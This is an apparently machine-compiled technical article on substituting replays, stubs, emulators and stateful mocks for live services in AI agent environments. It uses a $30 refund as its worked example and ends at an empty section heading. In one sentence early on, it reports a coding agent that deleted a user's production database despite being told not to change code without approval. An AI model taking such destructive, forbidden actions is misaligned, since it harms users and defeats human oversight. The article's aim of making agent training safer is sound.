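# Recording, Replaying and Mocking External Services in Agent Environments

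## What it means to replace a live service in an agent's environment

Developers who train or test AI agents often replace the outside services an agent uses, such as a payment processor, an email provider or a cloud platform, with substitutes. A substitute accepts the same requests as the real service and returns responses in the same format, but no money moves and no customer receives a message. Some substitutes play back responses recorded from the real service. Others, usually called mocks, are small working programs with their own data. The practice comes from software testing and long predates agents built on language models. It is harder with agents, because an agent chooses its own calls and can make one that nobody recorded or planned for.

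### Agents, episodes and side effects

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The system is usually a language model. It acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, such as "refund charge X by $30". The software returns a response, which can affect the model's next call. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run of the agent on one task. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs many episodes, gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring episodes more likely.

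Some calls only read information. Others have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted database table. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts harmful tool calls, which take effect immediately, with the older worry about harmful text, which does damage only if a person acts on it. It cites a coding agent that deleted a user's production database despite an instruction not to change any code without approval. A consequential state is a point in an episode where the agent's next action could cause serious or irreversible harm if the service were real. Examples are the moment before that deletion and the moment before an agent sends a refund, if it could choose the wrong amount or customer.

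An agent in training makes many mistakes, and on a live service they would have real effects. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, cites irreversible errors and poor reproducibility as reasons to avoid live services. Irreversible errors also make runs harder to reproduce. If an agent refunds a charge in one episode, the charge is already refunded when the next begins, so two runs of the same test start from different states. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with very long contexts, adds practical obstacles: slow account authentication, limits on simultaneous connections, and interfaces that change over time. Some providers offer their own test modes or emulators, which remove part of the difficulty.

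### Why developers construct consequential states

Agents rarely take irreversible actions in ordinary use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because a model classified the actions and Anthropic could not tell which ones were simulated. It also counts both correct and mistaken emails, so an agent is on the verge of doing irreversible harm even less often.

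Suppose a hazard, such as a database name that points to the production system when the agent expects a test copy, occurs once in 10,000 ordinary episodes. Collecting 100 examples of it then takes about a million episodes. If the developer starts each episode with the hazard already in place, it takes only 100.

*TAP* used a milder version of this in its experiments. On two of the benchmarks, the hazard was present in 10% of episodes under the assumed conditions of use, and Dong and colleagues raised the share to 40% during training. Their method compares the 32 episodes it samples for each request, so the change raised the average number of hazardous episodes per group from about 3 to about 13. To keep the agent from training as if hazards were that common, they multiplied the weight of each hazardous episode by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and of each safe one by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which restored the 10%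 rate in the objective.

If the hazard occurs in one episode in 10,000, only about one group in 300 would contain it. Training on the other groups would push the agent away from safety checks, because a check slightly lowers the reward in every episode and has no benefit where nothing can go wrong. Constructed states give the agent hazards to learn from, but the scoring also affects what it learns. When Dong and colleagues trained three models with a standard method that maximizes average reward, the models still caused harm in 86% to 99% of hazardous episodes on new tasks from one of these benchmarks.

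### A service as a state machine

To replace a service, a developer needs a description of what the service does. *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (Hossain, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of service. A stateless service's responses do not depend on earlier requests; the paper's example is an online newspaper. A stateful service's responses depend on what happened before. For example, a bank's response to a withdrawal request depends on the amount and on the current balance, which changes with each withdrawal.

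A state machine captures this in one line:

(response, next state) = *F*(current state, call)

The state is everything the service has stored that can affect a later response. The function *F* is the transition rule. For a stateless service, the call alone determines the response.

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the point with traffic between an identity-management program and a staff directory. A request to delete the entry for Judith returns "Not Found". The program then adds Judith, and a second delete request, identical except for its serial number, returns "Ok". The directory also tracks each record separately. Just after Judith is deleted, a request to delete Gavin returns "Not Found" because nobody has added Gavin yet. From the full set of recorded traffic, Hossain and colleagues inferred a model of the directory with 15 states and 117 transitions, which left out the contents of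 the entries.

In this description, a developer begins an episode at a chosen point by setting the current state and letting *F* run from there. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of workplace assignments that build on one another, provides the files and earlier results that a later assignment needs, so the agent can start that assignment without doing the earlier ones.

### The refund example

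A small example shows most of what can happen with a substitute. A customer paid $80 and is owed a $30 refund. A developer lets an agent handle the refund request once, under supervision, and records the calls and responses.

| Step | Call | Response | State after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the charge | $80 charge, $0 refunded | $0 refunded, no email sent |
| 2 | Refund $30 | Refund accepted | $30 refunded, no email sent |
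| 3 | Read the charge | $80 charge, $30 refunded | $30 refunded, no email sent |
| 4 | Send a confirmation email | Email accepted | $30 refunded, one email sent |

The calls at steps 1 and 3 are identical, but their correct responses differ because the refund at step 2 changed the state. A program that looks up recorded responses by the text of the request finds two matches and cannot determine which to return. It can return the correct one if it also counts occurrences, giving the first read the first stored response and the second read the second, but this works only while the agent keeps to the recorded order.

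The recording consists of the second and third columns of the table. It contains neither the state nor the transition rule. If refunds are in whole dollars, the charge has 81 possible states, from $0 to $80 refunded, and the recorded run visits two of them. The number of possible call sequences grows much faster than the number of states. If an agent has ten different calls available at every step, there are 10,000 possible sequences of four calls, and the recording contains one of them.

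A stateful mock instead rebuilds *F*. For the refund case, it needs a stored refund total, a list of sent emails and three rules. A read returns the total without changing it. A refund adds its amount to the total, or returns an error if the new total would exceed $80. Sending an email adds it to the list. With these rules, the mock responds sensibly to a $50 refund followed by a read, even though nobody recorded that sequence.

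The drawback of a mock is that the developer must know the service's rules. The recorded run doesn't show how the payment service responds to a refund larger than the remaining balance, because the agent never requested one. The $80 limit in the mock comes from documentation, more recordings or a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the mock will return the wrong response every time.

Several builders of replay tools describe similar limits of recordings. *Chronicle* (2026), a system for turning an agent's recorded runs into tests, stores the input and output of each call but not the work that happened inside it. Replay is therefore faithful as long as the output depends only on the recorded input, which is not the case for a call that reads a clock or a database, such as the read at step 3. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) considers an agent that makes calls that were not recorded. A fixed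 list of responses is not enough for such an agent, so the experiment needs an explicit rule for calls without a match, and it should reset any simulated state between attempts.

### From test doubles to agent environments

Programmers faced a simpler form of this problem in testing. Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) uses the example of a program that emails a customer when it cannot fill an order. To test the email without writing to real customers, the programmer replaces the email system with a stand-in. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, gave such stand-ins the general name "test double", after the stunt double who replaces an actor in a dangerous scene. Meszaros lists avoiding undesirable side effects among the reasons for using one.

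The terms from this period still cause confusion. A stub returns fixed answers and usually doesn't respond to calls it wasn't programmed for. A fake object has a working but simplified implementation, such as an in-memory database. A mock object, in the strict sense, is set up with a list of calls it should receive, and the test fails if it doesn't receive them. Agent developers use "mock" more loosely, and their "stateful mock" is close to Meszaros's fake object.

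Agents are a poor fit for Meszaros's advice that a double need not behave exactly like the real component and needs only the functions that the particular test will use. A programmer can usually identify those functions by reading the program, but an agent's calls are harder to list in advance, and the unplanned ones may matter most for safety. Meszaros also warned that a test with a double runs the software in a different configuration from production, which is equally true for agents, and advised keeping at least one test without the double.

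Developers began recording services' responses to avoid writing them by hand. Fowler's *Self Initializing Fake* (2009) describes a double that passes the first call to the real service, saves the response and returns the saved copy from then on. It doesn't check whether the copy is out of date, so in the refund example it would still return "$0 refunded" at step 3. According to NSHipster's *Replay* (2025), Myron Marston created VCR in February 2010, a Ruby library that records web traffic once, like a videocassette recorder, and replays it in every later test.

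Large companies needed the same thing for mainframes and partners' systems, which led to a class of software tools called service virtualization. Much of the research in this area was on generating responses automatically from recorded traffic, usually without tracking state. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (2016) presents a tool of this kind that worked at customer sites. The tool could handle requests that differed slightly from the recorded ones, but it ignored the service's history. The paper therefore recommends it for cases such as stateless services, or tests in which no two equivalent requests need different responses, and the refund example fits neither case.

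Researchers who measured how well language models use tools turned to substitutes mainly because live services were unstable, and less because they were dangerous. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), some early benchmarks used artificial tools for stability, while others, such as ToolBench, connected models to real online interfaces, which changed so often that many tools stopped working. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had a model write calls to ToolBench's interfaces, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. When they reran four methods from the original evaluation, all scored noticeably lower than the published results. In a separate test, they deliberately disabled a share of the working tools and scores fell again, which supports the view that missing services, and not just the models' own errors, were lowering the scores. Their solution combined stored responses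 with a language model that writes the missing ones.

Even with the Model Context Protocol, a newer standard expected to give models steadier interfaces to tools, tool servers keep changing as their developers release new versions (*MCPEvol-Bench*, 2026). Many recent environments therefore run local mocks that keep state. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) runs 80 tools on one mock server and resets it before every episode. When an agent adds a meeting, the mock calendar recomputes which times are free.

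*MCP-Atlas* (2026) runs its 1,000 tasks on 36 production tool servers with live endpoints instead of mocks, on the grounds that mocked environments leave out the rate limits, mismatched data formats and temporary errors that agents will meet in real use. The objection is fair, because a mock that never fails prepares an agent poorly for a service that does. The benchmark recovers some reproducibility by fixing the version of each server and restarting it between runs, but neither measure would undo an action taken on a live service, such as a mistaken refund.

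## Choosing a substitute for each service

Developers have six main substitutes for a live service, and an environment with several services usually combines them. The choice depends first on whether the service keeps state. Replay alone suits reads that don't depend on earlier calls, such as fetching a page of documentation. It doesn't suit payment accounts, mailboxes, cloud accounts and databases, where an agent can do the most harm, because they change when the agent acts on them.

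### The six options

A provider's test mode is a separate version of the service that the provider runs, with its own credentials and simulated data. A local emulator is a program on the developer's machine that imitates a provider's interface, in effect a stateful mock that somebody else has already written. The other four substitutes are the stub, replay, the developer's own stateful mock and the tool simulator. A tool simulator is a language model that writes the response a tool would have given.

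| Substitute | What it reproduces | What it omits | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's test mode | The provider's rules and stored objects | Real banks and deliveries, live response times | Nothing to build, but low rate limits | Small evaluations, checking a mock |
| Local emulator | Many of one provider's operations, with state | Throttling, some errors and newer features | Setup and updates | Cloud storage and infrastructure |
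| Stub | The format of a response | State and most errors | Minutes per call | Calls whose response barely matters |
| Replay | Exact past responses | Everything outside the recording | One supervised run | Stateless reads |
| Stateful mock | The rules its developer wrote | The rules its developer missed | Writing, checking and maintenance | Training on actions with side effects |
| Tool simulator | A plausible response to any call | Guaranteed consistency | A model call for every tool call | Large sets of low-stakes tools |

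Mocks are getting cheaper. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written mocks as brittle, costly to maintain and limited to a small fraction of a service's behavior. Its system generates mocks from a service's interface specification for less than $0.20 per service. But specifications often leave out business rules, such as a limit on the total refund.

Tool simulators appeal to companies with many internal tools. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to replace 281 tools at Dialpad, a business communications company. The live tools often had no isolated test environment, and fixed responses could not reflect what had already happened in a conversation. The simulator therefore receives the scenario and the conversation history, and can produce failures on request.

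### Payments

Stripe, a payment processor, calls its test environments sandboxes. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a sandbox stores simulated customers, payments and refunds that later calls can retrieve, but banks and card networks don't process anything. An account can have up to five general sandboxes, so parallel episodes have to share them, with each episode using its own customer and charge. Older accounts also have a "test mode" sandbox that shares some settings with the live account, so an agent that changes settings there could change the live ones too.

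Refunds in a sandbox are simpler than live refunds. A live refund can start as pending and succeed later, or appear to succeed and then fail. In a sandbox, Stripe completes refunds immediately unless the developer created the charge with a special test card. One such card makes the refund start as pending, and another makes it start as "succeeded" and change to "failed" a few minutes later. An agent trained only with ordinary test cards never encounters a refund that fails after it has told the customer the money is on its way. A third card simulates a fraud dispute after a partial refund, so refunding $30 of an $80 charge leads to a dispute over the remaining $50.

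Retries can also cause mistakes. Suppose the agent requests the $30 refund and the connection drops before the response arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the refund went through, and if it repeats the call, the customer may receive $60. To prevent this, the client attaches an idempotency key to the request, a unique string that lets the server recognize a retry. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of Stripe's API saves the first response and returns it for every retry with the same key, even if that response was a server error. It rejects a retry whose parameters differ from the original. Stripe can discard a key after 24 hours, and a call that reuses the discarded key counts as new.

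A substitute must store the keys to reproduce this behavior. Adyen, another payment company, needs a consistent data store to compare each request against earlier ones. A stub accepts both refund calls without storing either, so a double refund looks the same as a safe retry. Replay has the same flaw if it ignores the key.

Payment services also report events after the original call has finished, by sending messages called webhooks to the developer's server. Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* advises developers not to rely on webhooks arriving in a particular order. Developers can trigger synthetic webhooks by hand, but these don't correspond to real subscriptions in the sandbox, so an agent that looks up the subscription may find nothing. Creating a sandbox subscription and letting it run is a better test.

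Stripe provides simulated clocks for events that take weeks or months. A developer can set a clock to January 1, start a $50 monthly subscription and move the clock to February 1 to produce the next invoice. According to Stripe's *API and advanced usage*, a clock moves only forward, by at most two billing periods at a time, and each simulation holds up to three customers. To restart an episode, the developer therefore has to create a new simulation.

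Test modes usually allow less traffic than live services. Stripe's *Rate limits* lists limits of 25 requests per second in a sandbox and 100 in live mode. Klarna, which also processes payments, allows 5 new payment sessions per second in its test environment and 40 in production. Stripe discourages load testing in a sandbox because the limit is lower and the sandbox mocks the payment gateway, which changes response times. It recommends that developers run load tests against their own mock, with delays sampled from live calls. Reinforcement learning with many parallel episodes puts a similar load on the service, so the same advice applies.

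Stripe also publishes a mock server, stripe-mock, but describes it inconsistently. The billing guide says it closely reflects the interface's behavior, while the server's own documentation says that it is stateless, that its responses are hardcoded, and that Stripe has no plans to add state. The second description is far more specific and is the better guide for developers. In the refund example, stripe-mock would accept the $30 refund without storing it, so the charge returned at step 3 would not reflect the refund. It also cannot produce a chosen error and returns a success response instead, so an agent could refund $500 of an $80 charge without seeing anything wrong.

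Other programmers have written versions that keep state. localstripe stores the objects a client creates and returns them in later responses. PaperTiger adds a controllable clock, and its developers run the same tests against both the mock and real Stripe. Such checks matter because, as Stripe warns, imitations of its service might differ in "nuanced (and potentially dangerous) ways".

### Email

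Email is easy to replace with a capture server, such as Mailpit or MailHog, which accepts messages like an ordinary mail server but stores them instead of delivering them. The agent receives the usual confirmation, and the developer can check the recipient, subject and text of each stored message. If the agent sends mail through a provider's web API instead of the standard mail protocol, the developer also needs a small mock in front of the capture server to accept requests in the provider's format and store the messages.

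A capture server doesn't reproduce what happens after a message is accepted. In real use, a message to a mistyped address may bounce minutes later, a spam filter may hide a message, or a customer may write back. A capture server gives the same response whether a message is addressed to the right person or the wrong one, so the developer's scoring program has to check the address.

Developers should also find out which system sends each message. Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default. If the live account emails refund receipts automatically and the agent also emails the customer, the customer receives two emails, but a sandbox test produces only one.

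An agent that both reads and sends mail needs a mailbox with state. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built one in *Fara-1.5* to train agents that operate web browsers. They filled its database with the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, including project threads and matching calendar invitations. They used live websites for tasks that were safe and needed no login, and six sandboxed sites for tasks with logins or irreversible actions. A coding agent wrote each sandboxed site from recordings of people using the original, and people typically reviewed it three to five times before its behavior matched the original's.

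### Cloud services

Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues point out in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* that programs that manage cloud resources are slow and expensive to test on the real cloud. Emulators are the usual alternative, though the choice of emulator can change quickly. LocalStack, a widely used emulator of Amazon Web Services (AWS), archived its free community edition in March 2026. A rival called Floci had launched a week earlier and now covers four cloud providers, according to Quarkus, a software project that interviewed Floci's developers.

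Published coverage figures may not show how closely an emulator matches the real service. Floci lists 126 emulated AWS services, but a service can be on such a list even if only some of its operations work, and an operation can work in the common case but return the wrong error in a rare one. In the thesis version of *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar (2024) compared emulated and real responses for 255 operations of five services from AWS and Microsoft's Azure, found discrepancies and called the results "concerning". A developer should therefore test the operations that an agent's task depends on, including how they fail.

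Emulators also omit a real cloud's operating conditions. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) used Moto, an open-source AWS emulator, and lists among its limitations that Moto doesn't model the services' delays or throttling. An agent trained on such an emulator never has to wait for a server to start or handle calls rejected for coming too fast.

Some cloud interfaces have a dry-run flag, which makes the real service check a request without carrying it out. When the flag is set, Amazon's virtual server service checks whether the caller has permission and returns a special error if the real call would have been allowed. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, goes further and validates the whole request without saving the result.

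Dry runs use the provider's real permissions and rules, which an emulator can only approximate. But they change no state, so if an agent deletes a server in a dry run and then lists its servers, the deleted one is still there, and a sensible agent may try again. Dry runs are best for tests that end at the risky call and only check whether the agent would make it. They are dangerous if the agent controls the dry-run flag, because a call without the flag takes effect on the real service.

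### Databases

Databases are the easiest stateful services to replace faithfully, because the developer can often run the real software. For each episode, the developer can start a fresh PostgreSQL or MySQL server with test data in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs. The server applies the database's real rules, so the developer doesn't have to reimplement them. It still lacks the production system's size, other users and irregular data. A copy of the production data restores some of these, but the developer has to remove personal information first.

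Starting a separate server for each episode takes time and memory. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) does so only where necessary. Its web research tasks all share two servers, while its database-backed tasks get containers on demand. *WEFT* (2026) shares the running programs even between stateful tasks and gives each session a private database. A private database also lets the developer see exactly what the agent changed. Awadallah and colleagues compare the database row by row before and after each run, and a language model judges whether the differences match the task.

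The method with the least overhead is a rolled-back transaction. A transaction groups several changes so that the database can keep or discard them together. The developer opens one before the episode, lets the agent work inside it and discards the changes at the end. During the episode, the changes are visible only through the agent's connection.

Rolling back a transaction cannot undo some of the actions that matter most. In MySQL, deleting a table automatically commits the transaction, so a rollback cannot restore the table. PostgreSQL can restore it unless the agent commits the transaction first. A rollback also cannot recall an email that another program sent in response to a change. Relying on rollback is therefore safe only on a disposable copy of the database.

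### ToolSpace's three classes

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, developed a general rule for how much of each service to build. They collected more than 200,000 recorded agent runs and grouped the tools in them into 804 environments, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They then divided the environments into three classes:

- **Operation environments** have at least one tool that creates, changes or deletes objects. Each one gets a working database, which a research agent fills with data from the web. Dong, Sun and colleagues keep the environment only if it passes tests of its functions and state changes.
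- **State-query environments** only read part of a larger state, such as the files in a folder. The recorded responses already show parts of that state, so ToolSpace uses them to restore a starting snapshot.
- **Stateless environments** need no stored state of their own. Web search is an example. When a call matches a recorded one, ToolSpace returns the saved response.

Only 181 of the 804 environments (22.5%) were operation environments. To estimate the savings, Dong, Sun and colleagues applied their rule to 500 environments from an earlier project, which had generated data for all of them. The number of generated files would fall by 55.3%, from 2,724 to 1,218. They didn't measure the savings in money or computing time, and the remaining files may well be the harder ones to make.

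A tool's class depends on which other tools the agent has. If the agent could only read charges, the payment service would be a state-query environment and a snapshot would be enough. Once the agent can also issue refunds, reading charges requires a working database.

Any service that lets an agent issue refunds, delete data or send messages belongs in the first class, so replay alone cannot cover the most serious actions. *Firefly* (2026), which trains agents on replayed responses, kept 240 of about 3,000 tool servers and excluded stateful ones, so its agents cannot practice such actions. Replay can handle one kind of serious harm, which is leaking private data through a query to a stateless service. If an agent puts a customer's private data into a web search, a developer can detect the leak by inspecting the query.

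ToolSpace also provides some evidence that agents learn from environments with state. In one experiment, Dong, Sun and colleagues generated training tasks in which no call used an object that the previous call had changed. The trained model's score on a banking benchmark fell from 34.0 to 21.5, the largest drop on that benchmark among the six changes they tested.

### A decision procedure

These considerations suggest the following order of questions for a developer with a list of the agent's tools.

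1. Which tools read or change the same data? Treat them as one group. If no tool in the group changes anything, use replay for stateless reads and a snapshot for the rest.
2. Does a tool only send something out, with no later call that depends on it? Return a fixed confirmation and store what the agent sent.
3. Can the real software run locally, as most databases can? Run it in a container with fresh data for each episode.
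4. Is there a test mode or emulator? Use it if it reproduces the behavior that makes the situation risky, gives each episode a clean start and can handle the number of parallel episodes.
5. If not, build a stateful mock and compare its responses with the test mode's, or with recordings if there is no test mode.
6. Use a tool simulator for what is left, as long as an inconsistent response would not change the score.

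In the refund example, the refund changes what later reads return, so the first question rules out replay. The developer cannot run the payment company's software locally, so the test mode is the best choice for an evaluation of a few hundred episodes. The developer creates a new $80 charge for each episode and uses the special cards for some of them, so that the agent also encounters pending and failed refunds. The developer can also request a $90 refund to see how the service responds, which the recording did not show.

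The rate limit becomes a problem in training. Each episode needs at least four payment calls: one to create the charge, two reads and the refund. A million episodes need at least four million calls, which take at least 44 hours at 25 calls per second, and episodes that start together would have to wait for one another. A stateful mock avoids the limit. It needs to implement the refund total, the $80 rule, idempotency keys and refunds that fail later. The developer can then use the test mode to check the mock and run a final evaluation.

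The confirmation email goes to a capture server, where the scoring program checks the address and the amount. If the agent also looks up the company's refund policy, a recorded copy of the page is enough.

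## Recording real responses

A developer can replay recordings to the agent or keep them as fixtures, which are real request and response pairs for checking a mock. A payment service is therefore worth recording even if the agent will only use a mock of it.

### Where to intercept

A recorder can work at any of several points between the model and an external service. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a tool call, and a tool function turns it into a web request using a client library, which sends the request over the network to the payment service. Some tool functions run in a separate program called a tool server, and a recorder can work there too.

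| Place | What the recorder sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Web requests from any program, in any language | Traffic that avoids or rejects the proxy, and which tool call caused a request |
| Client library | Requests sent through the libraries it supports | Other libraries and other programs |
| Tool function | The agent's call and the response the agent reads | The web requests inside the tool |
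| Tool server | Every call to that server, from any agent | Tools outside the server, such as a local command line |

A network proxy relays traffic between a program and the internet. To read encrypted traffic, it presents its own certificate, which the program has to accept. Some applications accept only particular certificates and refuse the proxy's, according to *About Certificates* in the manual for mitmproxy, a proxy that can record and replay traffic. The developer then has to modify the application or leave its traffic unrecorded. If the developer lets large responses stream straight through, the proxy also doesn't store their contents unless a separate setting is on, according to mitmproxy's *Options*.

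In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, Mudasiru (2026) used a proxy to record agents' external calls and then replayed them with no outbound network access. All 250 replays, from five workloads, reproduced the recorded run. The test covered only playback, not the harder case of an agent that makes new calls.

Recorders in the client library are easier to set up, but each library needs its own support. VCR.py, a Python counterpart of the Ruby library VCR, replaces parts of the common web libraries while a test runs. VCR.py's *Changelog* shows how such a recorder can miss traffic. Until version 9.4.0, requests sent through one type of proxy bypassed the recorder because the underlying library used separate connection code for them. Until version 9.0.0, the recorder lost error responses from the library aiohttp if the program had set aiohttp to raise exceptions on errors.

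A recorder can also combine the two approaches. Microsoft (2023) describes a recorder for its Azure cloud libraries that reconfigures them to send their traffic to a proxy on the developer's machine.

For replay, the tool function or tool server is usually the best place to record, because the recording then contains exactly what the agent wrote and read. But the tool's code doesn't run during replay, so if a later version of the refund tool converts dollars to cents incorrectly, the replay will still return the old, correct response. A mock that imitates the service's web interface also needs fixtures recorded from the network or client library. A developer who needs both kinds of recording can record at two points and give each web request the ID of the tool call that caused it.

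### What to store

*Replayable Financial Agents* recommends choosing which fields to record based on what the developer will later want to compare. A developer who only wants to check whether the agent sent the right refund can record just the request. Replay requires recording more, because the environment has to find the right response and return it under the right conditions.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, record groups of cooperating agents so that they can replay a run up to a chosen point. Their recording is a bundle of six items:

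*S* = ⟨*T*, *s*₀, *c*, *G*, *O*, *R*⟩

*T* is the task, *s*₀ the starting state and *c* the configuration. *R* holds the model and tool calls with their results. *G* is a graph of which events depended on which, and *O* is the order in which they happened. Luan and colleagues store the order separately because the same dependencies can allow several orders. For example, two independent reads could happen in either order.

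Below is an illustrative record of the $30 refund, with the amount in cents as the service receives it.

```json
{
  "episode": "refund-014",
  "position": 2,
  "caused_by": "tool-call-2",
  "sent_at": "2026-11-30T14:05:12Z",
  "duration_ms": 412,
  "service": "payments-test",
  "service_version": "2026-10",
  "tool_call": {
    "name": "refund_charge",
    "arguments": {"charge": "ch_A1", "amount_usd": 30}
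  },
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "path": "/v1/refunds",
    "headers": {
      "Authorization": "<API_KEY>",
      "Idempotency-Key": "k-7f3a"
    },
    "body": {"charge": "ch_A1", "amount": 3000}
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 200,
    "headers": {"Content-Type": "application/json"},
    "body": {"id": "re_B1", "charge": "ch_A1",
             "amount": 3000, "status": "succeeded"}
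  },
  "tool_result": "Refund accepted",
  "error": null,
  "changes_state": true,
  "occurrence": 1,
  "writes_before": []
}
```

The error field is for calls that never received a response. If the connection drops, the response is empty and the error field contains "timeout". Without that field, the developer might discard the record as incomplete and lose one of the most useful cases, since an agent may issue a refund twice after a dropped connection.

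Recording how long each call took lets a replay reproduce the delays. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a replay program that waits as long as each tool call originally took, so that the load on the model's server is realistic. Training runs would normally skip the wait, but an agent that has to cope with slow tools needs it.

Old dates can cause errors during replay, for example when a login cookie has expired since the recording. According to mitmproxy's *Features*, the proxy moves dates in the response headers and cookie expiry times forward by the time elapsed since the recording. Those adjustments don't cover dates in the response body, so a refund made "today" in the recording may look months old to the agent. Setting the episode's clock to the recording date avoids the mismatch.

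Random values cause a similar problem. If the refund tool generates a new idempotency key in each run, no replayed request is identical to the recorded one. VCR.py's *Advanced Features* describes storing the random seed with the recording, so the program generates the same values during replay.

### Match keys

The simplest replay has no key and returns the responses in their recorded order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing business agents, gives an example of how this fails. An agent reads an insurance submission and then a policy. After a small change to its prompt, it reads the policy first and receives the submission's data, so the test fails even though either order is correct.

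A match key avoids this by identifying the response from the call. The four main types of key give different results in the refund example. The second column shows the result for the read at step 3, and the third shows the result for an extra read that was not in the recorded run and comes before any refund.

| Match key | Read after the refund | Extra read before the refund | $30 refund with a new idempotency key |
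|---|---|---|---|
| Exact request | Two matches | Two matches | Miss |
| Normalized request | Two matches | Two matches | Correct |
| Normalized request and occurrence number | Correct | Wrong: "$30 refunded" | Correct |
| Normalized request and preceding writes | Correct | Correct: "$0 refunded" | Correct |

An **exact-request key** covers everything in the request, including headers. undici's *SnapshotAgent*, a recorder for Node.js, comes close by default, matching all headers, the query and the body. An exact key rarely returns a response recorded for a different request, but any random value in the request causes a miss.

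The developer first normalizes the request by removing or standardizing the parts that don't affect the response, such as timestamps and random IDs. For example, OpenAI's models attach a random ID to each tool call. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a recorder that normalizes these IDs before matching requests, because replay would otherwise break.

Removing too many request details from the matching key is worse than removing too few, because wrong matches, unlike misses, usually go unnoticed. According to an older release page, VCR.py by default matches requests on the method and full address, but not the body. Payment services often put the refund amount in the body, so an agent that requests a $300 refund would receive the response recorded for a $30 refund, and the mistake would look like a success.

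Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for AI applications now called OGX, has a recorder that computes such a key. According to Llama Stack's *Record-Replay System*, the recorder writes the request's method, path and body as text, with the field names in alphabetical order, and computes a SHA-256 hash of that text. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same input and, in practice, different for different inputs. The recorder uses the hash to look up the saved response.

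The hash leaves out the host and the headers, so a request with a new password still matches. It includes every character of the body, so "Hello world" with and without a final line break produce different hashes, and so do temperature settings of 0.7 and 0.7000001. OGX's *Record-Replay System* argues that looser matching could hide a changed request by returning the wrong response. The documentation also says that parameter order changes the hash, but it doesn't, because the code sorts the fields first. The hash also omits the query string, the part of an address after the question mark. That may be harmless for calls to a model, which carry their content in the body, but a payment service might use the query string to specify whose charges to list.

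Llama Stack's *Test Recording System* (2025) later added the test's ID to the hash, so identical requests from two tests no longer share a response. A later Llama Stack code change, *feat(tests): make inference_recorder into api_recorder (include tool_invoke)*, replaces every file ID with the same placeholder before hashing, because the IDs differ between runs. The same change added recording of tool calls, using a hash of the provider, the tool's name and its arguments, so the two reads in the refund example would have the same hash.

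*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) uses different keys for model and tool responses. The key for a model's response is a hash of the whole request, including all the messages. The key for a tool's response is the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Because the messages usually contain the earlier tool responses, the model's key reflects what happened earlier in the episode. For example, an agent that has read "$30 refunded" sends the model a different request from one that has read "$0 refunded". The tool's key doesn't include this history, so both reads get the same key. This matters little in Nakajima's main example, which researches companies from a fixed set of documents, but it would matter for a payment account, which can change between reads.

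**Request and occurrence number.** VCR.py by default and mitmproxy both play each saved response once. Matching by occurrence number fails once the agent departs from the recorded order. If an agent checks the charge twice before refunding it, the second response would show that $30 had already been refunded, and the agent might reasonably decide not to refund anything.

**Request and preceding writes.** This key combines the normalized request with the ordered list of writes that came before it. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) uses a key of this type to avoid rerunning the same tool calls during training. It returns a saved result only if the agent's earlier calls also match. Otherwise, it runs the call in an isolated copy of the environment.

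Kumar and colleagues prove that the key can leave out reads if a response depends only on the current state and the call, and if the developer has correctly marked which tools change the state. Under the transition rule *F*, a read leaves the state unchanged, so removing it from the history leads to the same state and therefore the same response. The episodes must also begin in the same state.

Both assumptions can fail. Opening an email may mark it as read, which makes the call a write. A refund may change from "succeeded" to "failed" a few minutes later without any call from the agent, so two reads that follow the same writes can have different correct responses. TVCACHE treats every tool as a write unless the developer marks it otherwise, which is safe but causes more cache misses.

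The key should also include only writes to the same data. If it included every write, an agent that sent the confirmation email before issuing the refund would get a miss on the refund, even though the email doesn't affect the payment service's response.

Even a good key can only find responses that were recorded. In Kumar and colleagues' command-line tasks, where almost any command might change something, an average of 14% to 25% of calls matched, although the agent attempted each task many times. The average was 64% for video tasks, where only two of the six tools changed the state. Tools that took free text matched least often, because agents phrased the same question differently.

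### Recording writes in test accounts

As Nakajima points out, a tool that changes the outside world still does so on its first execution, when it is recorded, and only the replay is harmless. Developers should therefore record refunds, deletions and messages in a provider's test mode or in a separate account with nothing valuable in it.

For the refund example, a recording script would create a test customer and an $80 charge, run the four steps and send the email to a capture server. It should use credentials that work only in the test account. Creating a new charge for each run gives every recording the same starting state. The script can also make requests that would be too risky on a live account, such as a $90 refund, a second refund with the same idempotency key or a refund of another customer's charge.

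The recorder's own settings can cause errors in the recording. VCR.py has an option that allows a saved response to play more than once, and it also applies during recording. With the option on, the read at step 3 would get the saved response from step 1 instead of a new one from the service.

### Removing secrets and personal data

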